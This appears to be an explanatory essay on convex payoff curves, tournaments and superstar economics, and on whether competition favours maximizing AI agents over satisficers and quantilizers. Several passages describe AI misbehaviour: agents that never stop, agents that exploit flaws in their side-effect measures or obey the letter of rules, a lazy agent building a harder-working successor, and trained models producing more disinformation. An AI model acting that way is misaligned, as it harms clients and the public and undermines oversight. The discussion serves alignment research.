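# Economic domains with convex payoffs, where extra performance keeps paying

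## What a convex payoff is and why it matters for limited-ambition AI agents

A payoff curve relates how well someone does a task to what the result is worth to whoever pays for it. Its shape varies a great deal from job to job. A routine tax return for an employee with one salary and no investments has to be correct and on time. Once it is both, a preparer who checks the sums ten more times saves the client no further money. In a trading fund, better performance keeps adding value. A dollar that grows at 5 percent a year becomes $2.65 after twenty years, compared with $6.73 at 10 percent and $16.37 at 15 percent. Going from 5 to 10 percent therefore adds about $4, while going from 10 to 15 percent adds almost $10.

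The tax return has a bounded payoff, because performance beyond some level adds almost nothing and the payoff curve flattens. A payoff is convex when each further unit of performance is worth more than the one before, as with the fund, so the curve steepens. If V(p) is the value of a result at performance p, the payoff is convex wherever V(p + 1) − V(p) grows as p grows. A linear payoff, whose curve is a straight line, falls between the two. The fund is close to linear over a single year, since one more percentage point on $1 billion is $10 million whatever the starting point. Much of what follows also applies to linear payoffs, because often all that matters is that the curve does not flatten.

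You can't tell which payoff curve applies from someone's occupation alone. An accountant may file routine returns in spring and spend the autumn designing a tax structure for a multinational company, where a cleverer structure does save more money.

Heavy tails are a related idea, but they describe distributions of outcomes in which rare extremes hold a large share of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, since one billionaire in a stadium may own more than everyone else there combined, while height does not, since the tallest person there adds almost nothing to the crowd's total height. A steepening payoff curve can produce a heavy tail by turning modest differences in performance into large differences in reward.

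### The case against limited agents

These shapes matter in AI safety because some researchers want to build AI agents (systems that act over many steps toward an objective) with limited ambition. The usual contrast is with a maximizing agent, which keeps looking for ways to raise its objective however well it has already done. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a maximizer that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash.

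The oldest alternative is the satisficer, an agent that accepts an option once it clears a set threshold. The paper MIRI was announcing, by Jessica Taylor, introduced another, the quantilizer. It picks at random from the best fraction q of options, weighted by how likely a trusted source, such as a human, would be to choose them. The more recent *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* moves further from maximizing. It describes an attempt to do without a utility function, the numerical score that a maximizing agent tries to raise.

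The objection from convex payoffs runs like this:

1. Agents with limited goals are safer, because they are less likely to reach for extreme and harmful strategies.
2. Buyers of AI pay for performance.
3. Where payoffs are convex, an agent that settles for a good result gives up a large part of the available value.
4. Domains with convex payoffs hold the most valuable work.
5. So competition selects maximizing agents in the most valuable work, even if limited agents do well everywhere else.

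The fund shows how large the effect of the third step can be. Suppose a satisficer stops improving its strategy at 10 percent a year when a maximizer would have reached 15. After twenty years, the client ends up with $9.64 less for every dollar invested, which is more than the $6.73 the satisficer delivers in total. Stopping early on the tax return costs nothing. Supporters of limited agents acknowledge this kind of trade-off. MIRI says in its announcement that agents which look for good but not maximal strategies reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable AI.

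The last step holds even if nobody decides to deploy a maximizer, because the owner can adjust a satisficer's threshold or a quantilizer's fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, criticizes quantilizers because raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance, while the danger rises "until (possibly sudden) failure". A fund that trails its rivals has a reason to raise that level a little every quarter, which it would not have if its payoff curve were flat.

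Another way to limit an agent's ambition may not limit how well it works. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar under their own control matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the paper's running example, it would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. It could still take risks with a client's money. Most hedge fund traders are cautious about their own wealth, but their employers design bonuses that make them closer to risk-neutral when trading the fund's money. If that carries over to AI, the third step fails for this kind of limited agent. The approach requires somebody to recognize good work in order to reward it, which is easy with trading profits and much harder with research, as the paper concedes.

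### Skill, search, means and stopping

"Maximizing" covers at least four properties, and a buyer may want only some of them. People who make the argument tend to treat them as one property.

Skill is how good the agent's work is for a given effort. A skilled trading agent reads balance sheets and prices options correctly. Thoroughness of search is how many possibilities the agent examines before it settles on one, such as ten thousand candidate strategies instead of ten. The range of means allowed is the set of actions open to the agent. One agent may only buy and sell listed shares, while another may also spread rumors about a company or break into a rival's servers. Refusal to stop means continuing to work and use more resources after the result is already as good as anyone needs.

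A client of the fund gains from skill and, usually, from search. Spreading rumors and committing break-ins lead to prosecution, and an agent that will not stop keeps adding to the computing bill. The convex payoff therefore gives the client a strong reason to want skill and search, but a much weaker reason to want an agent that will do anything and never stop.

An agent can fail to stop whatever the shape of its payoff. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Suppose the broomstick's score is bounded, at 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. If the broomstick maximizes its *expected* score, it can never be certain that the cauldron is full enough, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability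 slightly, so it keeps adding water and floods the workshop. A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 can fill the cauldron and stop. It has no reason to flood the workshop, though its rule doesn't forbid it. Similarly, a maximizing agent could go on verifying a simple tax return forever, while an agent that looks for the best available trading strategy could have a fixed budget and a closing time.

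Designers may not be able to separate the four completely. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, draws similar distinctions between an agent with a small task, an agent with little impact on its surroundings and an agent that does not search too hard. It also gives a good reason to worry about mixing them. An agent told to keep its side effects low may work so hard to lower the measured side effects that it exploits even a subtle flaw in the measure. The same should hold for a fund that wants an agent to search exhaustively among permitted trades. The more strategies the agent examines, the more likely it is to find one that obeys the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. Buyers who want search without dangerous means may therefore be unable to get it reliably.

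A quantilizer gives up some search and some unusual means, because it doesn't single out the best option and its trusted source rarely produces bizarre ones. Where payoffs are convex, the lost search costs a lot of money. A rule that limits only the means, or only the stopping point, could cost much less.

### Headroom

A more capable agent can earn more only if there is room to do better. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls this room "headroom" and treats the amount above human level as an open question. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects.) She guesses that there is a lot of headroom but stresses that it varies by task.

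She finds little headroom where people already come close to a known best performance, as in tic-tac-toe, or where they have already collected most of the value. She suggests that forks are about 95 percent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer cannot double a fork's value. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably cannot forecast it much further ahead than people can.

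Grace's candidates for large headroom include tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck and doing the work twice as fast is twice as good, tasks where the best possible play may be far above anything yet seen (chess, perhaps), and tasks where people use very inefficient methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. She also includes competitive tasks, where the value of a given performance depends on the opponent, so the returns to doing a bit better do not diminish as long as the opponent keeps catching up. But if the game is zero-sum and every side can invest, nobody ends up better off. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally incredible virtual defense attorneys, which leaves everything as it was.

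Headroom is the distance between present performance and the limit, while convexity describes how value changes as performance approaches that limit. A calculator that handles a million digits has enormous headroom over a person, but almost nobody will pay for the last 999,000 of them. The competitive case matters most for the argument about AI agents because it separates value to the buyer from value to society. A better attorney may be worth millions to a litigant and nothing to society as a whole, and competition responds to the value to the litigant. The claim that convex domains hold "the most valuable work" can therefore be true of what buyers will pay but false of what the economy gains.

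In the same essay, Grace describes systems that push toward an outcome without searching for new ways to reach it, such as one that tidies a house using a large set of fixed responses. She suspects that commercial incentives may favor this weaker goal-directedness. Nate Soares of MIRI replied on Twitter that narrow non-optimizers "can exist but won't matter". He gave no reason there, but he may have meant that they would do only minor work, or that they could not protect anyone from more dangerous systems that somebody else builds. The argument from convex payoffs is one possible reason for the first view, though Soares does not mention payoffs.

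He later addressed the market more explicitly in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Can we just make it lazy?* argues that companies are unlikely to build "lazy" AI because the industry is competitive and users do not want an assistant that is lazy about their requests, but it gives no figures. The argument also relies on an ambiguity in "lazy", since a user who wants a request done properly is asking for skill and search, not for an agent that never stops. In a longer entry, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that trained-in restraint would not last in an AI capable of developing miracle cures, because pushing hard on the world is a simpler and more stable pattern for a planner than pushing a little and stopping. A lazy agent might also find that the easiest way to finish its job is to build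 a harder-working one. If they are right, buyers who want only skill and search will get an agent that never stops anyway. But that prediction is about how minds work, and payoff curves are not evidence for or against it.

### What the sellers of AI say

The most sweeping statement of the convex view comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which sells AI models. In *Three Observations*, a short essay published in February 2025, he writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He also writes that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

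The difference between exponential and super-exponential value matters for whether extra spending keeps paying. If intelligence I is the logarithm of resources R, each equal step in intelligence costs a constant multiple of the step before. If value is exponential in intelligence, so that V = e^(bI), then substituting I = ln R gives V = R^b. When b is below 1, each additional dollar adds less value than the last, even though value is convex in intelligence. Spending has a convex payoff only when b is above 1. Value that grows faster than any exponential eventually exceeds R^b for every b, which secures the case for spending more.

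Altman offers no measurement to support the claim, and OpenAI needs investors to believe it. The claim is also about society's total gain, so we can infer little from it about any particular buyer's payoff curve. The essay's main example hardly needs convexity, because many copies of a decent worker would produce a great deal of value anyway. Altman asks the reader to imagine an AI software engineer with a few years' experience, one that "will not have the biggest new ideas", and then to imagine a thousand or a million of them.

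In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026) names scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modeling as fields where licensing and outcome-based prices would let the company share in the value created. The following month, Altman said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs in exchange for a royalty on its discoveries, though it had no such partnerships at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). A royalty would tie the seller's income to the buyer's payoff curve, so these plans suggest where OpenAI expects that curve to be steep.

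Most customers seem to be watching how much they get per dollar. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reported in July that companies were increasingly routing work to cheaper models and demanding clearer returns, and that Friar, the CFO, was proposing to measure "useful intelligence per dollar". We would expect this if much of the work that companies give to AI has a bounded payoff, where a cheaper model meets the requirement as well as the best one does.

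Some researchers doubt that intelligence has increasing returns. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability, compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", as reported in the newsletter Noahpinion. Past some point the ball is nearly spherical and further work hardly shows. *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model in which thinking and physical capability are complements, so each needs the other to be useful. For example, a better plan for a bridge still needs steel and a crew. In that model, the extra output from more intelligence levels off however fast AI improves. But this claim, like Altman's, is about the economy as a whole. Even if total output levels off, there can still be markets where a slightly better trader or lawyer takes a fortune from a slightly worse one, and buyers in those markets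 will keep paying for better performance.

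## Three sources of convex payoffs: quality, rank and variance

A payoff curve can steepen for at least three reasons. Buyers may value better work more than proportionally (quality), the reward may go to whoever finishes ahead (rank), or someone may collect the gains from rare successes while losing little from failures (variance). The three can look alike on a chart of reward against performance, but they differ in what a seller has to do to earn more, and so in the kind of AI agent a buyer should want.

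### Quality

Suppose a pianist's ticket price is proportional to the quality of her playing, q, and her audience is proportional to q². Her revenue is price times audience, so V(q) = q × q² = q³. If she improves by 10 percent, from q = 1 to 1.1, her revenue rises by 33 percent, since 1.1³ = 1.331. Another improvement of the same size, from 1.1 to 1.2, adds 40 percent of her original revenue. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 model of superstars relies on a similar combination of price and audience.

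If every pianist plays 10 percent better and listeners respond by going to more concerts, the pianists can all earn 33 percent more. But if listeners have a fixed number of free evenings, a pianist who improves draws part of her larger audience from other pianists, and that part of her reward depends on rank.

### Rank

Two companies compete for one contract. Each company's score is its skill plus luck, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The higher score wins. With equal skill, each company has a 50 percent chance. An edge of 0.5 in skill raises the better company's chance to 64 percent, an edge of 1 to 76 percent and an edge of 3 to 98 percent. The better company's chance is Φ(d/√2), where d is its edge and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The edge is divided by √2 because both scores include luck.

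In a contest between two companies, the chance of winning rises steeply near parity and levels off far ahead. The first unit of edge adds 26 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 6. For the company that trails, each unit gained is worth more than the last until it draws level, so its payoff is convex, while the leader's is bounded. With more rivals, the convex part extends past parity. Against nine equally skilled rivals, a company with an edge of 0, 1, 2 or 3 wins about 10, 34, 67 or 90 percent of the time, so the second unit of edge is worth more than the first.

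The companies' chances depend only on the gap between their scores, so if both improve by the same amount, their chances don't change. A company therefore gains exactly as much from lowering its rival's score by one point as from raising its own by one point, which is not true of the pianist with the growing audience.

### Variance

A prospector samples claims whose yields are measured on a scale where the average is zero and the standard deviation is 1. Opening a mine costs 2, so he opens one only where the yield is above 2, and his profit is the yield minus 2. His expected payoff per claim is 0.0085. If the standard deviation doubles to 2, his expected payoff rises to 0.167, about twenty times as much, although the average yield is unchanged. If the standard deviation stayed at 1, the average yield would have to rise by about 1.4 to produce the same gain.

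He gains from variance because he can choose not to open a mine. If he had to open every mine, his expected payoff would be the average yield minus 2, however much yields varied.

When a payoff is convex and the outcome is uncertain, the average payoff is at least as large as the payoff from the average outcome. This is Jensen's inequality, which the textbook page *Jensen's Inequality* gives as E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X]) for any convex function g, where E means the expected value. If the pianist plays at quality 1 every night, she earns 1 a night. If she plays at 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, she earns (0.125 + 3.375)/2 = 1.75 on average. For a curve that flattens, the inequality reverses, which is why people want a tax preparer whose work is consistent.

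### Tournaments and pay

Economists call a contest with fixed prizes for each place a rank-order tournament. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, a working paper that became a classic article in 1981, used the idea to explain pay inside companies. Two workers each produce output equal to skill plus luck. The winner gets W₁ and the loser W₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker invests in skill until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to expected winnings:

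(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

Here μ is skill, C′(μ) is the cost of one more unit of it, and g(0) measures how likely a near tie is. With luck distributed as in the contract example, g(0) is about 0.28, so when the prizes are $1 million apart, a small improvement is worth about $280,000 per unit of skill. How much the workers invest depends on the gap between the prizes, since the level of the prizes only affects whether they enter. If luck becomes twice as variable, near ties become half as likely and the employer has to double the gap to get the same investment.

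The model can explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she is promoted to president, even though her skills have not tripled. The president's salary is a prize that motivates people throughout their careers, including those who never win it. Lazear and Rosen show that, for risk-neutral workers, such prizes are as efficient as paying for each unit of output. They may also be cheaper where employers can see who did better but not by how much.

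Pay that rises steeply with rank doesn't prove that the value of the work rises as steeply, because part of the increase is there to motivate people to work for promotion. An AI agent doesn't need that incentive, so a chief executive's salary is weak evidence of what a company would pay for a slightly better AI executive.

### When contestants choose their own risk

In many contests, competitors can also choose how much their results depend on luck, a possibility Lazear and Rosen set aside. Suppose one of the two companies doubles the standard deviation of its luck without changing the average. Its chance of winning rises from 24 to 33 percent if it is one unit behind, but falls from 76 to 67 percent if it is one unit ahead. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) likewise concludes that a contestant should generally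 maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one.

The share of contestants who win also matters. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, riskier performance improves a contestant's chances when fewer than half of the contestants win, and safer performance does when more than half win. If one of ten equal contestants competing for one prize doubles the standard deviation of her performance, her chance of winning rises from 10 to about 24 percent. If all ten do so, each has a 10 percent chance again, and their results vary more.

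Real contestants seem to behave roughly this way. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and risk-taking*, found that professional biathletes take higher risks when competition is more intense. Top-ranked mutual funds attract markedly larger inflows from investors. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) reports that funds in the leading group at the end of June then reduce their risk relative to funds in the middle. The evidence that other funds take more risk is weaker, since an earlier study by Busse found no increase.

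Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that a standard tournament leads to too much risk and too little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that if both players choose high risk, differences in effort matter less to who wins, so both can work less. Overconfident players may take less risk, because each believes that he is the favorite. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the most moderate output, which would suit a research lab poorly.

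Large prizes do better in more recent models. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), contestants choose their effort together with almost any pattern of luck, provided that the luck averages zero and output can't be negative. The paper's example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a railway company's contest to find the best locomotive. The horse-powered Cycloped was fairly predictable, the ambitious Novelty could fail spectacularly, and Rocket won. In the model, giving the whole budget to the winner maximizes expected effort for a wide range of cost functions. When each unit of effort costs less than the one before, more unequal prizes raise both the average and the spread of output. When each unit costs more, they raise only the spread.

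That last result is surprising because, without a choice of risk, giving everything to the winner would *minimize* effort when each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. Contestants could only try for an extreme result by working erratically, and bursts of very hard work are especially taxing. A bold design produces the same spread of results with less strain. Kim and colleagues note that earlier models, including Hvide's, restricted the kinds of risk available, which may explain part of the disagreement.

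In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets each contestant choose a whole distribution of performance at a cost. For a broad class of costs, he finds that more unequal prizes lead to output with a higher mean but more risk. Any buyer whose payoff rises with output and never flattens would like that output at least as much as the output from more equal prizes. A buyer with a bounded payoff might well prefer the output from more equal prizes, because the extra risk could outweigh the higher average. In this model, then, convex payoffs for buyers are a reason to give contestants convex payoffs.

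The conclusion can change when luck has a heavy tail and contestants can't choose it. Among ten contestants with normally distributed luck, the luckiest is on average about half a standard deviation ahead of the next. The Pareto distribution is a standard heavy-tailed one, and its tail exponent measures how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer, with a lower exponent meaning a heavier tail. With an exponent of 2, the best draw is on average twice the second best. When the gaps at the top are that large, a little more effort rarely changes who comes first, so a big first prize motivates contestants less. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that sharing the prizes can then produce more effort. In extreme cases, including power laws, the best scheme rewards everyone except the last-place contestant.

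Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, find a similar split when contestants must also pass a minimum standard. The winner should take everything if a large lucky break makes further luck less likely, but everyone who passes should share the prize equally if it makes further luck more likely.

In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2025) look for the prizes that secure the most effort in the worst case when the organizer doesn't know how luck is distributed. Their solution rewards every place except the last, with a distinct top prize. In their model with quadratic effort costs, an organizer who gives everything to the winner instead could lose up to 35.5 percent of that effort with four contestants and up to 98.9 percent with ten. They mention that AI may change the distribution of luck in ways an organizer can't easily assess, so a prize scheme that worked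 for human contestants may stop working.

### How to tell the three apart

Most real payoffs mix the three sources. To help separate them, we can ask what happens if everyone improves equally, if one party makes more attempts, and if one party takes more risk while its average stays the same.

| Change | Quality | Rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone improves | Everyone earns more | Nobody's chances change | Everyone earns more |
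| One party makes more attempts | Little changes, unless practice improves the work | Its chances rise and its rivals' chances fall | Its expected payoff rises and nobody loses |
| One party takes more risk | It usually gains a little | It gains if it is behind or few can win, and loses if it is ahead | It gains a lot |

If the pianist's quality swings 10 percent either way, she gains only 3 percent on average, whereas doubling the spread raises the prospector's expected payoff twentyfold. If all claims become richer by 0.5 and the bar stays at 2, every prospector's expected payoff more than triples. In a race to publish a result, the bar is the best rival's work, so it rises when everyone improves. An apparent variance payoff is then largely a rank payoff.

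Rivalry also changes when it makes sense to stop making attempts. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) compares a lone searcher with players who compete for a fixed prize by making repeated, costly attempts. Suppose each attempt costs 0.01. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lone searcher accepts anything in the top 14 percent. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has a longer upper tail, she holds out for the top 1 percent. The longer tail makes her more selective because she keeps whatever value she finds.

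If two players compete for a prize of 1 with no limit on attempts, each keeps trying until an attempt lands in the top 2 percent, under either distribution. The general rule is 1 − F(λ) = Nc/W, where the left side is the chance that an attempt clears the bar λ, N is the number of players, c is the cost per attempt and W is the prize. A third player lowers the bar to the top 3 percent, and the players' total spending equals the prize on average. If attempts are limited and cheap, an extra rival can instead make each player pickier. People who search longer when the possible finds become more extreme are therefore probably earning from the finds themselves, while people who respond only to the prize, the cost and the number of rivals are probably in a contest.

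Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that payoffs for AI companies tuning model architectures depend on both rank and quality. The companies want to beat their competitors, but a better model also earns more regardless of its rank, and more than one company can profit.

### What each source rewards in an AI agent

A quality payoff rewards better work. An agent that stops at quality 1 when it could have reached 1.1 forgoes a one-third increase in revenue, so the buyer wants skill and a thorough search. The buyer has no reason to want the agent to harm anyone else's work.

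A rank payoff rewards being ahead of rivals, by whatever means. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to competing ones. After training on the audience's comments, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56 percent of the time, and human readers preferred them about as often. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose more, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, though Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent.

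Most of the harmful behaviors that El and Zou measured became more common after training, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. But they compared the trained models with the same models before training, not with models trained to reach a fixed score, so we can't tell how much of the change came from rivalry and how much from trying to please an audience. A rank payoff also gives a clear leader less reason to keep improving. A company with an edge of 3 already wins 98 percent of the time, so further improvement can raise its chance of winning by at most 2 percentage points.

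A variance payoff rewards more attempts and bolder ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) presents a training method for problems where one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, raises the average reward and can push the model toward safe answers. The paper's method instead raises log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the best results count. If a safe approach always scores 1 and a bold one scores 5 once in ten tries and 0 otherwise, the bold approach has half the average reward. But with β = 1, its E[e^R] is 15.7, compared with 2.7 for the safe one.

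Researchers gave the model 25,600 attempts at a problem for about $500. On one task, it wrote code for a graphics processor that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The thousands of worse attempts did no damage because the researchers could discard them. If failed attempts hurt other people, the payoff may still be convex for the owner, but it isn't for society.

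Training for the best attempt can make a typical attempt worse. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Walder and Karkhanis found that rewarding the best of a growing number of attempts keeps a model's answers more varied and helps it solve more problems at least once. But *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that some methods of this kind do substantially worse than others on a single try, despite similar success over 32 tries. This may not matter to a buyer who can check and discard 31 failures, but it will matter to a client who needs one correct tax return.

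## Superstar markets: how small differences in talent become large differences in pay

Rosen built his 1981 model of superstars to explain why the leading performers in many professions earn far more than people who are almost as good. The model assumes that buyers do not accept more work of lower quality in place of better work, and that one performer can serve many buyers at little extra cost.

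### Rosen's model

Clement (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*, cites Rosen's observation that hearing several mediocre singers in turn is no substitute for hearing an excellent one. In the model, this is partly because a performance takes up the listener's time however good it is. Suppose an evening at a comedy club costs a listener $20 in time and travel, and each unit of a comedian's quality is worth $10 to her. If z is the comedian's quality, she will pay up to 10z − 20 dollars for a ticket. That is $10 at quality 3 and $13 at quality 3.3, so a comedian who is 10 percent better can charge 30 percent more.

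The better comedian also wants a larger audience. Telling a joke to a thousand people takes no more effort than telling it to ten, but halls, travel and publicity cost more as the audience grows. If reaching m listeners costs 0.005m² dollars, a comedian earns the most by expanding the audience until adding one more listener costs as much as a ticket. The comedian of quality 3 then earns $5,000 and the one of quality 3.3 earns $8,450, or 69 percent more.

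Now suppose a new technology cuts the cost of reaching listeners to one-fifth of its former level. Every comedian wants a larger audience, and the extra supply pushes down the price of a unit of quality, say from $10 to $8.

| Quality | Ticket before | Audience before | Income before | Ticket after | Audience after | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $5 | 500 | $1,250 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
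| 3.0 | $10 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $4.00 | 2,000 | $4,000 |
| 3.3 | $13 | 1,300 | $8,450 | $6.40 | 3,200 | $10,240 |

The best comedian's pay rises by 21 percent, the second-best's falls by 20 percent, and the third-best has to find other work, although nobody's talent has changed. The best now earns 156 percent more than the second-best.

Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whose theory Clement describes, reach a similar result without any monopoly power. In their model, cheaper copying at first raises every performer's pay at the same rate. Even cheaper copying then crowds out the least efficient performers, and eventually the best one takes the whole market.

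### The arrival of television

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested Rosen's prediction using the arrival of television in the United States. Before television, successful entertainers typically played to a few hundred people. The first stations had to film most of their shows near their antennas, because pictures sent over long distances were poor. Each new station therefore gave local entertainers a much larger audience. A government plan determined which places got stations first, so Koenig could compare entertainers' incomes in places with and without a station, before and after it opened.

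When a station opened, the share of local entertainers in the top 1 percent of American wage earners roughly doubled. Gains were smaller just below that level. The share of entertainers in mid-paid jobs fell, and total entertainer employment shrank by about 13 percent.

Two events make it unlikely that television stations simply opened where entertainment was already booming. In 1948, regulators found an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licenses for four years. Top pay did not jump in the places that had been due to get stations next. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, filming moved to national centers and local stations stopped affecting local top pay.

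*Superstars and Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), reproduces estimates from Koenig's project in which a television station raised the potential audience of the largest local show by about 350 percent, while pay at the 99th percentile of entertainers rose by only about 15 percent. Stars can collect what their audience is worth only if several buyers bid for them. Incomes became more unequal where there was more competition for talent, according to LSE's *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages*.

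Koenig designed the test so he would not have to measure talent. It is good evidence that greater reach concentrates income at the top, but it can't show whether the winners were better than the entertainers who lost their jobs.

### Chief executives and the size of firms

A chief executive can usually run only one firm, so the value of her decisions depends on the firm's size. A decision that adds 0.01 percent to a firm's value is worth $1 million at a $10 billion firm and $50 million at a $500 billion firm. Larger firms therefore outbid smaller ones for slightly better executives.

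Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), turned this idea into a formula. They rank firms by size and executives by talent, so that the best executive runs the largest firm. Each firm pays for talent up to the point where a slightly better executive would cost as much as she adds. Adding up these steps from the bottom of the ranking gives

w(n) = D × S(n*)^(β/α) × S(n)^(γ − β/α)

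Here w(n) is pay at the nth largest firm, S(n) is that firm's size, S(n*) is the size of a reference firm (the 250th largest) and D is a constant. The exponent α describes how unequal firms are in size, γ how an executive's impact grows with firm size, and β how talent is spaced near the top. Gabaix and Landier estimate that α and γ are about 1 and β is about 2/3, so pay is proportional to S(n*)^(2/3) × S(n)^(1/3). A firm eight times as large therefore pays its chief executive twice as much. But if every large firm grows sixfold, pay also grows sixfold, because the firms competing for the same executives have grown too. Firm values and executive pay both rose about sixfold in the United States between 1980 and 2003.

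The differences in talent implied by this calculation are tiny. If the 250th-largest firm, worth $25 billion, could have the best chief executive for a year at no extra pay, its value would rise by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. Yet in the model, the best executive earns about $53 million, more than six times the $8.3 million earned by number 250. The 250th firm would lose money by paying that much, but a much larger firm would not.

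Moving to a larger firm also increases the reward for improving. Scheuer and Werning (2015), in *The Taxation of Superstars*, use Gabaix and Landier's estimates to study how earnings respond to taxes. If keeping 1 percent more of each extra dollar would raise people's earnings by 0.25 percent while they stay in the same jobs, it would raise them by 1 percent once they can move to better jobs.

Gabaix and Landier inferred executives' talent from their pay, assuming that firms compete freely for them. This measures talent as boards perceive it, and they think true talent varies more. Pay can also rise for reasons unrelated to talent. In their model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay double what similar firms pay, competition doubles all executives' pay.

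The model has fit the data on executive pay well in recent decades. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that firm value fell by 17 percent and executive pay by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009, and that both then rose by about a fifth. The model fits poorly before 1970, when American firms grew but executive pay hardly changed, and in Japan, where pay did not follow the rise in firm values during the 1980s. Because it fails for decades at a time, the model probably leaves out something important, such as social norms or the habit of promoting from within.

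### Does performance follow a power law?

Neither model requires talent to have a heavy tail. Gabaix and Landier's estimate of β even implies that executive talent has an upper limit. But some psychologists have argued that performance itself is far more unequal than a bell curve allows.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They checked whether a normal distribution or a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law, fitted each sample better. The public broadcaster BTPM (2012) reported that the Pareto distribution fitted better in 186 of the 198. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out ratings by supervisors, because many companies instruct supervisors to grade along a bell curve.

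Fitting the data better than a bell curve is weak evidence for a power law, since many other skewed distributions would also fit better. Aguinis later compared more distributions with Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley. In 2017 they reported that in about three-quarters of 229 samples, the best fit was a distribution whose upper tail thins out faster than a power law's. The top performers still produced much more than the average, but extreme cases were rarer than the 2012 paper implied.

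The choice of people to study also affects the shape of the distribution. The 2012 study counted only researchers who had published in one of the top five journals in their field. Suppose that research ability follows a bell curve and that only people more than two standard deviations above the average get into those journals. About 73 percent of them would fall within half a standard deviation of the cutoff, with the rest spread along a long tail, so the sample would not look like a bell curve even though the population does. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett made a broader version of this criticism in 2014, arguing that performance looks closer to a bell curve when studies cover the full range of workers and of what they do.

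Some of the measures also count prizes. Grammy nominations go to only a handful of musicians, however close the others came, so the counts are skewed even if the quality of the music is not. The evidence is enough to reject the bell curve for output in many fields, but it doesn't show that the best workers are ten or a hundred times as capable as the average worker.

### Luck and shared familiarity

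Moshe Adler doubts that stars need to be more talented than their rivals. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) restates a theory he first published in 1985. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about her, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the news, so they do better to follow an artist whom other people already follow. If several equally talented singers start out together and one happens to attract a few more listeners, new listeners will prefer her. Her lead will then grow, and her rivals can't win listeners back even by charging less.

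Adler argues that the winner can still end up rich after would-be stars compete through publicity, because when there are many candidates, each has a small chance of winning and so spends little. This is his reply to the objection that they would spend so much that nothing would be left for the winner. But the candidates' combined spending could still use up much of the prize.

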